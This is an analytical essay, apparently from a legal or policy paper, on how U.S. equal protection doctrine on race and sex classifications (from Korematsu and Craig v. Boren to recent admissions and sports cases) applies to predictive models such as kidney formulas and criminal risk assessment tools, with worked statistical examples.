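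American officials held individual hearings for people of German and Italian ancestry. In his dissent in Korematsu v. United States, Justice Robert Jackson imagined Korematsu beside a German enemy alien, an Italian enemy alien, and an American-born citizen on parole for treason. Only Korematsu would have broken the law by being there, because the exclusion order applied to people of Japanese ancestry. The order ignored a treason conviction, which is surely a better sign of disloyalty than ancestry.

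Murphy noted that nobody of Japanese ancestry had been accused of espionage or sabotage after Pearl Harbor while still free. In his official report, General John DeWitt, who issued the orders, called the lack of sabotage "a disturbing and confirming indication that such action will be taken". If both sabotage and its absence count as evidence of danger, no data could have shown his prediction of sabotage to be wrong.

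### What the government withheld

The evidence was even weaker than the dissenters knew. Forty years later, federal trial judge Patel set the conviction aside because the government had knowingly withheld information from the courts (*Court Reverses Korematsu Conviction*, 1984). DeWitt's report claimed that Japanese Americans were using illegal radio transmitters and signaling to ships from the shore, but the Federal Communications Commission and the FBI had both contradicted this. Edward Ennis, a Justice Department official, wrote in a 1944 memo that there had been no signaling, "as General DeWitt at the time well knew".

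Ennis and his colleague John Burling tried to warn the Supreme Court in a footnote to the government's brief. They wrote in a draft that parts of DeWitt's report conflicted with "information in the possession of the Department of Justice". A revision softened this to a conflict with the department's "views", and the final brief did not mention a conflict.

Patel concluded that the Supreme Court had seen "a selective record". She did not decide whether the full record would have changed the result. Her order could correct errors of fact but not of law, so it cleared Korematsu but left the 1944 precedent in place.

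### How the order survived "rigid" scrutiny

The majority announced a strict test but barely examined the government's evidence. It relied on *Hirabayashi v. United States* (1943), which had upheld a curfew for people of Japanese ancestry. As Patel recounts, the Court in that case asked only whether the officials responsible for defense had "reasonable ground for believing that the threat is real". That test is much closer to what lawyers now call rational basis review. Jackson complained that no court had taken evidence on whether the orders were necessary, and that the majority therefore had to accept DeWitt's "unsworn, self-serving statement".

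Murphy's test sounds weaker than the majority's because it required only a reasonable relation between the order and an immediate public danger. But he checked the army's claims one by one, and on that basis he would have struck the order down. For a designer or auditor, the name of the test matters less than whether someone independent examines the evidence. A vendor's own study showing that its tool needs race would deserve about as little trust as DeWitt's report.

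Jackson also warned that *Korematsu* would lie about "like a loaded weapon" for any official with a plausible claim of urgent need. The U.S. Supreme Court (2018) finally disowned the decision in *Trump v. Hawaii*, calling it "gravely wrong the day it was decided". The case concerned a presidential order restricting entry by citizens of several countries, most of them with Muslim majorities. The majority, in an opinion by Chief Justice John Roberts, called the order neutral on its face, applied rational basis review and upheld it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, welcomed the repudiation of *Korematsu* but said the majority "redeploys the same dangerous logic". She meant that it had again accepted a thin claim of national security for a policy that she believed came from hostility to a group.

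Scholars have doubted how much the repudiation achieved. Greene, in *Is Korematsu Good Law?*, calls it "empty" because *Korematsu* stands for many propositions and the Court did not specify which ones it was rejecting. *Korematsu, Hirabayashi, and the Second Monster* warns that the curfew decision may have survived. These complaints are fair because the 2018 opinion condemned relocating citizens to camps explicitly on the basis of race, but did not explain how much proof courts should demand when officials next say they have no time to assess people individually.

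### The test today

Later cases added some of the rigor that was missing in 1944. In *Adarand Constructors v. Peña* (1995), a dispute over federal incentives for hiring minority-owned subcontractors, the U.S. Supreme Court held that strict scrutiny covers every federal, state or local racial classification. It also denied that the test is "strict in theory, but fatal in fact", meaning that the government must have a real chance of passing, although in practice it rarely passes.

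In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2023) struck down the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina and gave the fullest recent statement of the strict scrutiny test. The Court interpreted "narrowly tailored" to mean that using race must be "necessary" to achieve the government's compelling interest.

Compliance with the Voting Rights Act may be a third compelling interest, alongside prison safety and the remedy for specific past violations. FindLaw reports that the majority in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) reaffirmed that compliance could justify drawing districts by race. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) explains that Louisiana still lost because the Court decided that the Act did not require the district the state had drawn. According to the opinion's official summary, the Constitution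 "almost never permits" a state to discriminate by race.

Prison safety is the interest that most resembles prediction. In *Johnson v. California* (2005), California had been assigning new inmates to cells by race for up to 60 days because it expected gang violence between races. Even in this case, the Court did not approve the policy. It told the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny and observed that almost every other prison system managed without segregating inmates by race.

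The universities failed strict scrutiny mainly because nobody could measure their goals. Harvard's goals included training future leaders and producing new knowledge. The U.S. Supreme Court called these goals commendable but asked how a judge could tell when a university had trained enough leaders, or how many fewer it would train without considering race. By contrast, a judge can ask whether separating prisoners for a time will prevent injuries, or whether back pay makes up for what a worker lost to discrimination.

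The Court also objected to the racial categories. "Asian" combined students of South Asian and East Asian origin, so a surplus of one group could mask a shortage of the other. "Hispanic" had no settled definition, and North Carolina's lawyer did not know how the university classified applicants from Jordan, Iraq, Iran or Egypt. A university focused on underrepresentation would apparently prefer a class that was 15 percent Mexican to one with 10 percent drawn from several Latin American countries, although the second is arguably more diverse.

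The Court also objected that the programs used race as a stereotype and as a negative. Harvard had once argued that a Black student "can usually bring something that a white person cannot offer". The Court called this a stereotype. It also reasoned that because places are limited, preferring some applicants must hurt others, and it cited a lower court's finding that considering race had cut Asian American admissions at Harvard by 11.1 percent.

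Finally, neither program had an end date. The universities offered to review their policies regularly, but the Court said this was not enough. Black students had made up between 10.0 and 11.7 percent of those Harvard admitted in each class from 2009 to 2018, which the Court took as a sign of racial balancing. The dissent replied that the applicant pool had changed little too. That is a good statistical point, since a stable applicant pool can produce stable admissions without a quota. Better evidence of balancing was that admissions committee meetings began by comparing the racial breakdown with the previous year's.

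### Questions for a model that uses race

A designer who wants to use race as a model input can turn these objections into questions about the model.

A predictive model always has a measurable target, such as arrest within two years, so it avoids Harvard's problem of vague goals. But the target may not be important enough to justify using race, or may even be the wrong one. Public safety might be a compelling interest, yet arrest is only a rough measure of it. The designer should be able to name the harm the tool prevents, measure how much of it is prevented, and say what result would show that race is no longer needed.

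Narrow tailoring calls for a different comparison from the one designers usually make. Let $L$ be the error of the best model that uses a given set of features. $X$ is the features already in the tool, $R$ is race, and $Z$ is other facts that the designer could collect. The usual way to measure what race adds is

$$L(X) - L(X,R)$$

But if race must be necessary, the designer should measure what it adds after making a serious effort to find alternatives:

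$$L(X,Z) - L(X,Z,R)$$

Courts have not written the test as a formula, but it fits Murphy's complaint well. The army may have learned something from a person's ancestry when it knew nothing else about them, but after a hearing, ancestry would have added little or nothing. The second difference can be close to zero even when the first is large, because race was only a proxy for a fact that nobody had bothered to collect.

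The designer also needs to check how the race field was filled in, including whether the defendant or a police officer did it and how it classifies someone with one Black parent and one white parent. A model has to put each person in some category, and the choice can move a score by several points.

The time limit should be a date or a measurable condition, after which the race term is removed from the model. A promise to retrain the model every year is the kind of periodic review that the U.S. Supreme Court rejected. Calling the measure temporary is also not enough, since the *Korematsu* majority called the exclusion temporary too.

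### Why accuracy is not enough

A designer could still argue, under the questions above, that race makes the tool more accurate. Suppose a tool judges 10,000 defendants and gets 3,000 of them wrong, and adding race as an input reduces the errors to 2,940. That net improvement of 60 may consist of 230 corrected decisions and 170 new errors. The accuracy figure reflects only the net change, but each of those 170 people has a separate complaint under equal protection, because the tool would have judged them correctly without knowing their race.

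The Supreme Court's treatment of stereotypes supports the same conclusion. Harvard's claim about what a Black student can "usually" bring is a claim about averages. The majority objected to judging a person by the average and did not try to prove the claim false. A race coefficient judges people this way by design, because it shifts the score of every member of a group for the same reason. A model with interactions between features can vary the shift, but the shift still depends on group membership. The Court still allowed universities to consider an applicant's own account of how race had affected his or her life, since that is information about the applicant.

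The Court came close to ruling on race in risk assessment in *Buck v. Davis* (2017). At a Texas murder trial, a psychologist had told the jury that being Black made the defendant, Duane Buck, statistically more likely to be violent in the future. The Court decided the case on the failings of Buck's own lawyer, who had called the psychologist. But without first asking whether the psychologist's statistics were right, it also wrote that it would be "patently unconstitutional" for a state to argue that race makes a defendant dangerous.

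Accuracy is still relevant, because there can be no case for using race if it adds nothing to a prediction. Accuracy also matters more when the person being scored benefits from a correct answer. A defendant has little reason to want a more accurate tool if it will keep him in jail, but a patient usually wants an accurate diagnosis, so medicine is a harder test for the rule.

### A kidney formula with a race term

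Doctors judge how well the kidneys work by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), which is roughly how much blood they filter each minute. Measuring it directly takes hours, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The standard American formula from 2009 used creatinine, age, sex and race. If the patient was Black, it multiplied the result by 1.159:

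$$\text{GFR}_{\text{Black}} = 1.159 \times \text{GFR}_{\text{other}}$$

A higher glomerular filtration rate (GFR) means healthier kidneys. In the United States, adults can start building up waiting time for a transplant when their GFR falls to 20. A patient whose estimated GFR was 18 without the race term would qualify. The race term raised that estimate to 20.9 for a Black patient with the same age, sex and blood test, who then had to wait until the disease got worse.

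Supporters of keeping race argued that it corrected a real error. In the studies behind the formula, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured GFR. Lesley Inker and colleagues tested the options against direct measurements in 2021. The table gives the median error in milliliters per minute, adjusted for body size.

| Formula | Black participants | Other participants |
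|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Deleting the race term was the worst option for Black participants. The refitted formula makes the two groups' errors more similar in size but opposite in direction, and the gap between those errors grows from 3.2 to 7.5. Estimates that are too low also do harm, because they can lead doctors to cut a dose of chemotherapy, withhold a diabetes drug or turn away a healthy kidney donor.

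The first argument for removing race is that the formula classified patients only as Black or not Black, with no category for mixed ancestry. Researchers had often attributed the difference between the two groups to muscle mass, but the evidence for this was thin, and muscle mass varies widely within any race. The old formula also tended to make Black patients look healthier than they were, which mattered because Black patients in the United States develop kidney failure at several times the rate of white patients.

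The most important fact for strict scrutiny is that an alternative to using race existed. Cystatin C ($Z$ in the notation above), another substance in the blood, depends much less on muscle than creatinine does, and its relation to GFR differs little by race. Inker and colleagues found that a formula using both creatinine and cystatin C, without race, was more accurate than the new creatinine formula and left smaller differences between the groups. Race added a good deal of information to creatinine alone, but much less once a laboratory also measured cystatin C.

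The kidney formula therefore does well on the purpose requirement, because a correct diagnosis is important and doctors can check the estimate against a direct measurement. It does badly on the requirement for racial categories, and it had no end date. Whether it was necessary depended on the cost and availability of a cystatin C blood test. A clinic that could not get the test in 2009 could reasonably claim necessity, but a large hospital that can get it has a weak claim. Where the test is out of reach, the rule may require a less accurate estimate for the patients it is supposed to protect.

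At least one appeals court has applied strict scrutiny to the use of race in medical treatment. In *Mitchell v. Washington* (2016), a state doctor advised against a drug treatment for a Black man in state custody who had hepatitis C, partly because the treatment worked less well in Black patients. The Ninth Circuit held that the state needed a compelling justification and had offered none, but it did not hold the doctor liable because the law had been unclear. The decision suggests that a public hospital could not defend using race in an algorithm merely by citing a published success rate.

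American doctors have since mostly dropped the race term from their kidney formulas, for their own reasons. A task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended the 2021 formula and wider use of cystatin C, and American laboratories have largely switched to that formula. The national transplant network banned race-based estimates in 2022. The next year it began requiring hospitals to identify Black patients whom the old formula had delayed in joining the waiting list and to credit them with the lost time. This requirement also uses race, but it is tied to a specific, identified harm. By early 2024, more than 14,000 patients had received credit.

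Other specialties have made similar changes. The American Heart Association left race out of its 2023 formulas for heart disease risk, and the American Thoracic Society recommended lung function standards that don't use race the same year. The lung standards classify more Black patients as having impaired breathing, which can qualify them for disability payments but also rule them out for some jobs and operations.

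## Sex and intermediate scrutiny

Courts almost never let a government use race to predict what a person will do, but they sometimes let it use sex. The test for sex classifications comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Craig v. Boren* (1976), which concerned an Oklahoma law on beer sales. Oklahoma defended the law with arrest statistics, and the justices argued over what the statistics proved, so parts of their opinions read like a dispute about a predictive model.

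### The Oklahoma beer law

In 1972, Oklahoma made 18 the age of adulthood for both sexes, except that stores could sell beer with up to 3.2 percent alcohol to women from the age of 18 but to men only from 21. Craig, a man under 21, sued along with Whitener, who had a license to sell the beer. Craig turned 21 before the Supreme Court decided the case, which ended his claim, but the Court allowed Whitener to continue on behalf of her young male customers.

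The state defended the law as a road safety measure. The Court agreed that road safety was important and did not decide whether it was the law's real purpose, although Oklahoma's lawyer admitted that he could not say it was. A related law barred 18-year-old men, but not women, from working in places that made more than a quarter of their sales from the beer, a restriction that had little to do with driving. Justice John Paul Stevens suspected that the legislature was repeating a stereotype about how mature young men and women are.

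The case therefore depended on how closely the law's distinction between men and women fit its purpose. Oklahoma's best evidence was arrest figures from 1973 for people aged 18 to 20. Police had arrested 427 men and 24 women for driving under the influence, and 966 men and 102 women for drunkenness. The U.S. Supreme Court put the arrest rates at 2 percent of men and 0.18 percent of women.

The state's other surveys were weaker. None of them measured the danger of 3.2 percent beer, which was "nonintoxicating" under Oklahoma law. The figures on traffic deaths and injuries did not record whether the victims had been drinking. National figures showed that men made up more than 90 percent of drunk-driving arrests across all ages, which gave no reason to single out men under 21. Oklahoma had collected its data while the beer law was in force and had no comparison data, so nobody could tell whether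 the law had prevented any drunk driving.

The justices also doubted the arrest figures, suggesting that police arrested "reckless" young men but chivalrously escorted young women home. A roadside survey in Oklahoma City partly supports this. It found alcohol in the blood of 14.6 percent of male drivers under 20 and 11.5 percent of female ones, a ratio of about 1.3. Men were 78 percent of the drivers in that age group, or about 3.5 for every woman. These figures imply about 4.5 male drinking drivers for every female one, yet police arrested almost 18 times as many men as women for driving under the influence. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in drunk driving, since the survey counted even tiny amounts of alcohol and more of the men may have been drunk. But a model trained on these arrests would partly learn whom the police chose to arrest.

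The law would have done little even if sex had been an excellent predictor. It banned selling the beer to young men but not their drinking it, so a 19-year-old man could ask a 19-year-old woman to buy it for him. How well a law fits its purpose therefore depends on how the government uses a prediction as well as on how good the prediction is.

The majority also objected more broadly that "proving broad sociological propositions by statistics is a dubious business" and in tension with the idea of equal protection. In a footnote, it cited a national study of teenage drinking, in which 25.3 percent of white teenagers and 15.2 percent of Black teenagers were moderate to heavy drinkers. If such statistics were enough to justify a law, a state could let only Black teenagers drink. The Court struck down Oklahoma's law by seven votes to two.

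### "Male" as a classifier

Oklahoma's rule flagged every man aged 18 to 20 and no woman. Applying the Court's percentages to 100,000 men and 100,000 women gives these results:

| | Arrested | Not arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Men (flagged) | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Women (not flagged) | 180 | 99,820 |

The rule catches 2,000 of the 2,180 people whom police arrest, or 92 percent. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are correctly flagged, is only 2 percent. The relative risk, which is the men's arrest rate divided by the women's, is about 11. The correlation coefficient between being male and being arrested is

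$$\phi = \frac{2{,}000 \times 99{,}820 - 98{,}000 \times 180}{\sqrt{100{,}000 \times 100{,}000 \times 2{,}180 \times 197{,}820}} \approx 0.09$$

A designer could call sex a strong predictor because of the 92 percent and the relative risk of 11, or a useless one because of the other two numbers. The U.S. Supreme Court called "a correlation of 2%" an "unduly tenuous" fit, but the 2 percent is actually the precision. The mistake made little difference to the result, since the actual correlation of 0.09 also sounds tiny. But correlation would be a bad measure of fit here, since it is low mainly because arrests are rare. Even if all 2,180 people arrested had been men, it would have been only about 0.10.

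The Court also described both percentages as arrests for drunk driving, but they match the arrest counts only if they include arrests for drunkenness too. Counting both offenses implies a population of about 70,000 young people of each sex. Counting drunk driving alone would imply about 21,000 men and 13,000 women, which is hardly plausible. If there were 70,000 of each, police arrested about 0.6 percent of the men and 0.03 percent of the women for drunk driving. Using these rates lowers the rule's precision by more than two-thirds and raises the relative risk to about 18.

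Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, thought that precision was the wrong measure and that the state needed only to show that young men drove drunk sufficiently more often than young women to justify treating them differently. He pointed out that police arrested about 1 percent of the whole age group, so the majority's complaint would apply even more strongly to a ban on selling the beer to anyone under 21, which would not involve sex. He also objected that young men had no history of discrimination that called for closer review.

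Rehnquist was right that low precision is an objection to the ban itself rather than to its use of sex. In the example, a ban for both sexes would burden 197,820 people whom police never arrest, about twice as many as Oklahoma's rule did. Yet the majority said Oklahoma could set any age limit that was the same for men and women. A state can therefore fix the constitutional problem by making its rule less accurate, so no measure of total error will match the Court's idea of fit.

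Precision still comes closest to capturing the majority's objection. Stevens wrote that the state was punishing 98 percent of young men for the sins of the other 2 percent. He thought it especially unfair to impose an undeserved burden on people because of their sex, an accident of birth. An age limit would burden everyone under 21, and everyone would outgrow it. Stevens added that the one relevant physical difference between the sexes made the law look perverse, because men are generally heavier and can drink more before their driving suffers.

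### Bodies and averages

In *Michael M. v. Superior Court* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a California law that made it a crime for a male to have sex with a girl under 18 but did not punish the girl. Four of the justices who voted to uphold it accepted that the state wanted to prevent teenage pregnancy. They reasoned that only girls can become pregnant, so girls already had a strong deterrent and the law supplied one for boys. In their view, the law "realistically reflects" a difference between the sexes and does not stereotype anyone.

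The law in *Michael M.* rested on a physical difference with no exceptions among males, since no boy can become pregnant, but the law's effect on behavior was much less certain. The dissenters objected that California had not shown that punishing only males prevented more pregnancies than punishing both sexes would.

The Virginia Military Institute, a state college, admitted only men and trained them by a harsh "adversative" method. In *United States v. Virginia* (1996), Virginia argued that the method did not suit most women. The Supreme Court did not need to dispute this, because some women wanted the training and could meet the physical standards. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's opinion for the Court held that estimates about most women could not justify turning away women whose talent placed them "outside the average description".

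High precision is not enough to save a sex classification, at least when the state could easily find the exceptions. Oklahoma's rule, which was struck down, had a precision of only 2 percent. But suppose that 990 of every 1,000 women would hate Virginia's college or fail its tests. A rule rejecting all women would then have a precision of 99 percent and still be unconstitutional, because Virginia could test each applicant. Rational basis review does not require individual testing, so Massachusetts could retire a healthy police officer at 50 without looking at his test results.

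The legal scholar Mary Anne Case wrote in 2000 that virtually every sex classification the Supreme Court had struck down over the previous quarter century was "overwhelmingly, though not perfectly, accurate". By her account, accuracy did not decide these cases, so a designer cannot rely on average accuracy alone to show that a sex-based rule would survive the Court's scrutiny.

### Fit as a whole and fit for a subclass

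The Court treated averages more favorably in *West Virginia v. B. P. J.*, its June 30, 2026, decision on girls' sports teams. West Virginia's law barred B. P. J., a transgender girl, from those teams. She had started puberty blockers before male puberty and later took estrogen. She accepted that the state could have separate teams and keep most males off the girls' teams. But she argued that the state's two reasons, safety and fair competition, did not apply to transgender girls like her because they had no physical advantage.

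The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that males generally have advantages in height, strength and speed, and that a sex-based line served safety and fairness closely enough. He judged the fit by "the overall problem the government seeks to correct", so a state does not have to compare athletes one by one or make exceptions for small groups. He wrote that the law would be valid even if B. P. J. was right about the science.

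He argued on practical grounds that judges could not do the comparison fairly. They would have to work out how drugs had affected each transgender athlete and then compare that athlete with individual boys and girls in the same sport. Boys who were no stronger than the average girl might demand exceptions too. Sports also have a fixed number of medals, and many teams have a fixed number of places, so an exception for one athlete can make another lose her place.

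Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, thought that the Court should first find out whether B. P. J. was right. She did not predict who would win and wanted a trial court to examine the evidence. Her disagreement with Kavanaugh is easiest to see with numbers. Let $s$ be the share of the excluded students to whom the state's reasons do not apply. The rule's precision is then

$$P(\text{reasons apply} \mid \text{excluded}) = 1 - s$$

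If a state excludes 10,000 students and its reasons fail for 10 of them, the rule's precision is 99.9 percent overall and zero for those 10. Kavanaugh would uphold the rule because of its overall precision, while Sotomayor would ask why the state could not make an exception for the 10 students. A model with excellent overall accuracy can fail a small group of users in the same way.

Sotomayor asked for exceptions for distinct, easily identified groups, not for every individual, and she relied on earlier cases about unmarried fathers. New York let an unmarried mother, but not an unmarried father, veto the adoption of her child. In *Caban v. Mohammed* (1979), the Supreme Court rejected this sex-based rule for a father whose relationship with his children was much like their mother's. Four years later, in *Lehr v. Robertson*, it accepted the rule for a father who had never established a relationship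 with his child.

She also argued that the size of the burden matters. In *Nguyen v. INS* (2001), the Supreme Court upheld a law that gave citizenship automatically to the foreign-born children of American mothers but required a formal step from unmarried American fathers. A father could take that step fairly easily, for example by swearing that the child was his. B. P. J. had no way to show that she did not fit the state's generalization. A designer can similarly ask whether someone the model describes badly has an easy and realistic way to correct their score.

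Kavanaugh replied that Sotomayor's approach would amount to strict scrutiny. Sotomayor answered that a state using race must show it has no workable alternative, whereas a state using sex may start with a generalization and require individuals to show that they belong to a group it does not fit. The state can also refuse an exception that would defeat its purpose or cost too much. On weaker boys, her view was that the state aimed to remove the advantage of being male, which a short boy still has, rather than every difference in size or strength.

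The dissent has the better reading of the older cases. Kavanaugh had to say that *Lehr* had described *Caban* incorrectly, and he took his "overall problem" test from free speech cases. His worry about judges comparing athletes is reasonable, but West Virginia's schools had already made such comparisons. From 2016 until the ban, a transgender girl could join a girls' team if her school decided that competition would remain fair, and other schools could appeal to the state athletic commission. Sotomayor found it inconsistent to treat transgender girls as numerous enough to threaten girls' sports but too few to count when judging the law's fit.

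### Whether *Craig* and *B. P. J.* agree

The simplest way to reconcile the two decisions, though it does not explain *Virginia*, is to compare how much of each restricted group the state's reason did not fit. Kavanaugh's caveat about an "especially large subclass" supports this reading. Oklahoma's reason failed for roughly 98 percent of young men, surely a large enough subclass. Students in B. P. J.'s position were a tiny part of the group that West Virginia excluded. In *Virginia*, however, the college lost even though the state's generalization may have been true of nearly all women.

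A better explanation is that the Court trusts sex more as a sign of physical difference than as a predictor of behavior. Pregnancy and athletic performance depend heavily on the body, while drunk driving and a taste for military discipline are matters of conduct and character, where men and women differ only on average.

The distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because athletic ability is also a statistical tendency, and Kavanaugh acknowledged that some males are no stronger or faster than typical females. It makes sense mainly because arrests depend on how the police treat men and women, while a stopwatch gives the same time whoever holds it. Stereotypes can also shape behavior. Rehnquist suggested in *Craig* that young men might drive recklessly because people expect them to. He thought this supported the law, but it could also be a reason for the state not to repeat the stereotype.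 Finally, people are usually responsible for their own conduct, so blaming a careful driver for other men's drinking seems worse than putting a slow boy on the boys' team.

This explanation reconciles the cases' results better than their methods. In *Craig*, gaps in the evidence counted against the state. In *B. P. J.*, the majority called the science unsettled and deferred to the legislature. Sotomayor objected that the majority took this deference largely from cases that applied rational basis review, and that in *Virginia* the Court had taken a "hard look" at the state's research. A state defending a sex-based model would prefer the approach of *B. P. J.*, particularly if its validation studies were weak or mixed.

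The majority gave some reason to think it would not extend that approach very far. Kavanaugh repeatedly called sports distinctive and contrasted them with ordinary jobs and education, where the government often has to treat people without regard to their sex. Everyone in the case also agreed that separate teams were lawful, so the dispute was only about who could join them.

### Sex in risk assessment tools

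Reoffending is conduct, so a risk assessment tool that uses sex looks more like Oklahoma's beer law than a sports team. But the court did not apply intermediate scrutiny in the best-known case about such a tool. According to MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016), a judge referred to a COMPAS report that rated the defendant, Loomis, as high risk, then sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, partly because COMPAS considers gender.

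Loomis brought this claim under the right to due process, which guarantees fair legal procedures, but he cited *Craig*, an equal protection case, to argue that even an accurate generalization about men can be unconstitutional. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that he had not brought an equal protection challenge. It rejected his due process claim both because it thought that using gender made the tool more accurate and because he had not proved that the judge actually relied on gender.

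The choice of claim determined who had the burden of proof. Loomis needed clear and convincing evidence that gender had affected his sentence, which is hard to produce when the company that makes COMPAS keeps its method secret. Under intermediate scrutiny, Wisconsin would have had to justify using gender. It might have struggled, because it had not yet completed a study of how well COMPAS worked on the state's population. *Loomis* is therefore weak support for the view that using sex as an input is constitutional.

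The court also did not settle how COMPAS used gender. Loomis said that it treated being male as a risk factor. The state said that it gave men and women the same assessment and then compared each person with others of the same gender, a method called norming. The two methods can move scores in opposite directions. Suppose a raw score is higher than those of 60 percent of men and 80 percent of women, and that four-fifths of defendants are men. That score is at the 64th percentile of all defendants. Norming moves a man with that score down to the 60th percentile and a woman up to the 80th, whereas treating maleness as a risk factor would raise the man's score relative to the woman's. If women reoffend less often than men with the same raw score, norming makes the comparison between them less accurate, even though the court appealed to accuracy.

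Two years before *Loomis*, the legal scholar Sonja Starr argued in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* that using gender in sentencing fails the constitutional test. She reads the Supreme Court's cases to mean that a true generalization about a group cannot justify discrimination that would otherwise be unconstitutional. She also calls the tools' predictions about individuals "wildly imprecise" and finds no compelling evidence that they beat judges' informal predictions. She thinks less discriminatory tools would probably do as well.

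Starr's most interesting objection is that the tools estimate how likely a person is to reoffend, while a judge choosing a sentence needs to know how that sentence would change the likelihood. A man might be at high risk whether he spends two years in prison or six. The beer law had the same weakness, since it could identify a riskier group without making anyone safer. Starr also ran an experiment with fictional cases, which suggests that the tools lead people to give the risk of reoffending more weight relative to other aims of sentencing. If so, the tools affect how much weight judges give to risk as well as how accurately they estimate it.

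The main argument for including sex is that leaving it out is unfair to women. Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment* summarizes a 2016 study of the PCRA, a tool that federal probation officers use. The study, by Jennifer Skeem, John Monahan and Christopher Lowenkamp, found that the tool predicted arrests well for both sexes but overestimated how often women would reoffend. Unlike the PCRA, the federal prison system's PATTERN tool scores men and women separately. PATTERN dates from 2019 and helps determine who can earn early release.

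Suppose 800 men and 200 women have identical records, and that 50 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women will reoffend. A tool that does not use sex as an input gives all of them the average risk of 46 percent, which is 4 points too low for the men and 16 points too high for the women. The error is larger for the women because men make up most of the data.

Whether leaving sex out of the tool harms women or helps men depends on the cutoff. If judges detain everyone whose predicted risk is above 40 percent, they will detain all 200 women, including 140 who would not have reoffended, and spare no men. If the cutoff is 48 percent, the same tool flags nobody, while a tool that uses sex would flag all 800 men, half of them wrongly. The Wisconsin Supreme Court therefore overgeneralized when it said that accuracy benefits defendants, since a man who will not reoffend can be better off with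 the less accurate tool.

The claim that such tools overestimate women's risk also depends on what counts as reoffending. The PCRA study used arrests. If police are less likely to arrest a woman than a man for the same conduct, as the justices suspected in *Craig*, some of the apparent overestimate comes from police behavior. Police behavior probably doesn't explain all of it. Both sides in *Loomis* appeared to accept that men have higher rates of reoffending and violent crime than women, and criminologists have found the difference in violence for as long as official records have existed. Still, an auditor would want to repeat the comparison with an outcome that depends less on police discretion, such as missed court dates.

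In this example, 50 percent of the men reoffend, so the tool's precision is much higher than the 2 percent for Oklahoma's law. Its relative risk is much weaker, at about 1.7 instead of 11. Neither figure shows that the tool needs to use sex. Precision is high because reoffending is common among people with that record, and a tool that ignored sex would already reach 46 percent. The better test, from the discussion of race, is how much the feature adds after the designer has collected other relevant facts. Intermediate scrutiny, unlike strict scrutiny, does not require a state to rule out every alternative, but a state that has never tried one could say little in response to Starr.

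After *B. P. J.*, a state could argue that its tool describes men accurately as a group and that the state owes low-risk men no exception. That argument seems weaker for bail or sentencing than for sports. Kavanaugh excused states from comparing individuals partly because judges would find such comparisons nearly impossible, but judges compare individual defendants every day, and a risk assessment tool is meant to help them do so. A mistake can also keep a defendant in prison for years.

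A designer could compromise by using sex only to lower women's scores. In the example, women would get 30 percent and men would stay at 46, so no man would score higher than he would with a tool that ignored sex. This would remove the error that harms women, and a court might well prefer it to a tool that raises men's scores. But it would still rate a man 16 points higher than a woman with the same record, and the law struck down in *Craig* likewise let young women buy beer that young men could not.

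## Turning the tiers into rules for a metric

In their 2025 paper on how US courts may scrutinize risk assessment tools, Nguyen and colleagues make the most direct attempt to turn the tiers into instructions for a designer. They place every feature on a single scale of how much scrutiny it deserves and mark three points on it. Each point adds a rule for the features above it.

### Three thresholds on one scale

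Each tier covers a range of the scale instead of a single value, because courts can treat two features in the same tier differently, as they do with race and alienage.

Let $s$ be the amount of scrutiny a feature deserves. The designer must exclude the feature from the inputs when $s > t_{\text{input}}$, equalize results across its values when $s > t_{\text{parity}}$, and ignore it in the similarity function when $s > t_{\text{similarity}}$.

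The authors suggest that the thresholds come in this order:

$$t_{\text{input}} < t_{\text{parity}} < t_{\text{similarity}}$$

Ordering the three rules reduces the combinations available to a designer from eight to four: no rules, the input ban alone, the input ban with parity, or all three. An auditor who had decided that the similarity function must ignore race would then know that the other two rules also apply to race.

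The paper uses COMPAS to show that parity should have a higher threshold than the input ban. COMPAS leaves out race, but people still argue over racial parity. Race has clearly passed the threshold for the input ban but may not have passed the one for parity.

Their case for putting similarity highest starts from the thought experiment about someone who wants equal results across races but still counts two people of the same race as more alike. They then argue in the other direction, using someone who leaves race out of the similarity function because they believe all races are equally prone to violence. That person should also expect equal risk across races, and so should accept parity. But someone else might leave race out because they think past discrimination has made arrest rates differ by race. That person need not want equal flag rates.

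The federal probation tool PCRA is a clearer counterexample to the proposed order of the input ban and parity, which rules out pursuing parity without an input ban. PCRA overestimates how often women reoffend, and a simple way to make its scores equally accurate for men and women is to use sex as an input. A designer who did so would be pursuing one kind of parity by sex without an input ban.

The authors call the order "potential" and "unvalidated", and leave open whether it makes sense to rank the thresholds at all. The only placement they feel sure of is that the input threshold lies below the strict scrutiny range, because tools leave out race and national origin. They also acknowledge that the courts' ranking is not legally binding for recidivism tools.

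They say less about what determines a feature's position on the scale. The tiers come from courts, but under the paper's definition, a feature passes a threshold if "people believe" that the matching rule should apply to it. Courts and the public may disagree.

### What state rules allow as inputs

Nguyen and colleagues searched the legal database Westlaw for cases, statutes and regulations to find out what the law already requires, and discarded decisions that higher courts had overturned. They found agreement that race and national origin should not be inputs, but disagreement about sex and age.

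The agreement on race is solid, but the evidence on national origin is weak. A sample COMPAS questionnaire has no question about it, and the authors found no literature discussing its use in any recidivism tool. They infer an "implicit consensus", but nobody may have considered the question. A New York statute that they do not list is better evidence. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. Criminal Procedure Law Section 510.45*, the results of a pretrial tool must be "free from discrimination" by race, national origin, sex "or any other protected class". But this rule applies to results, so a tool could break it without using national origin as an input.

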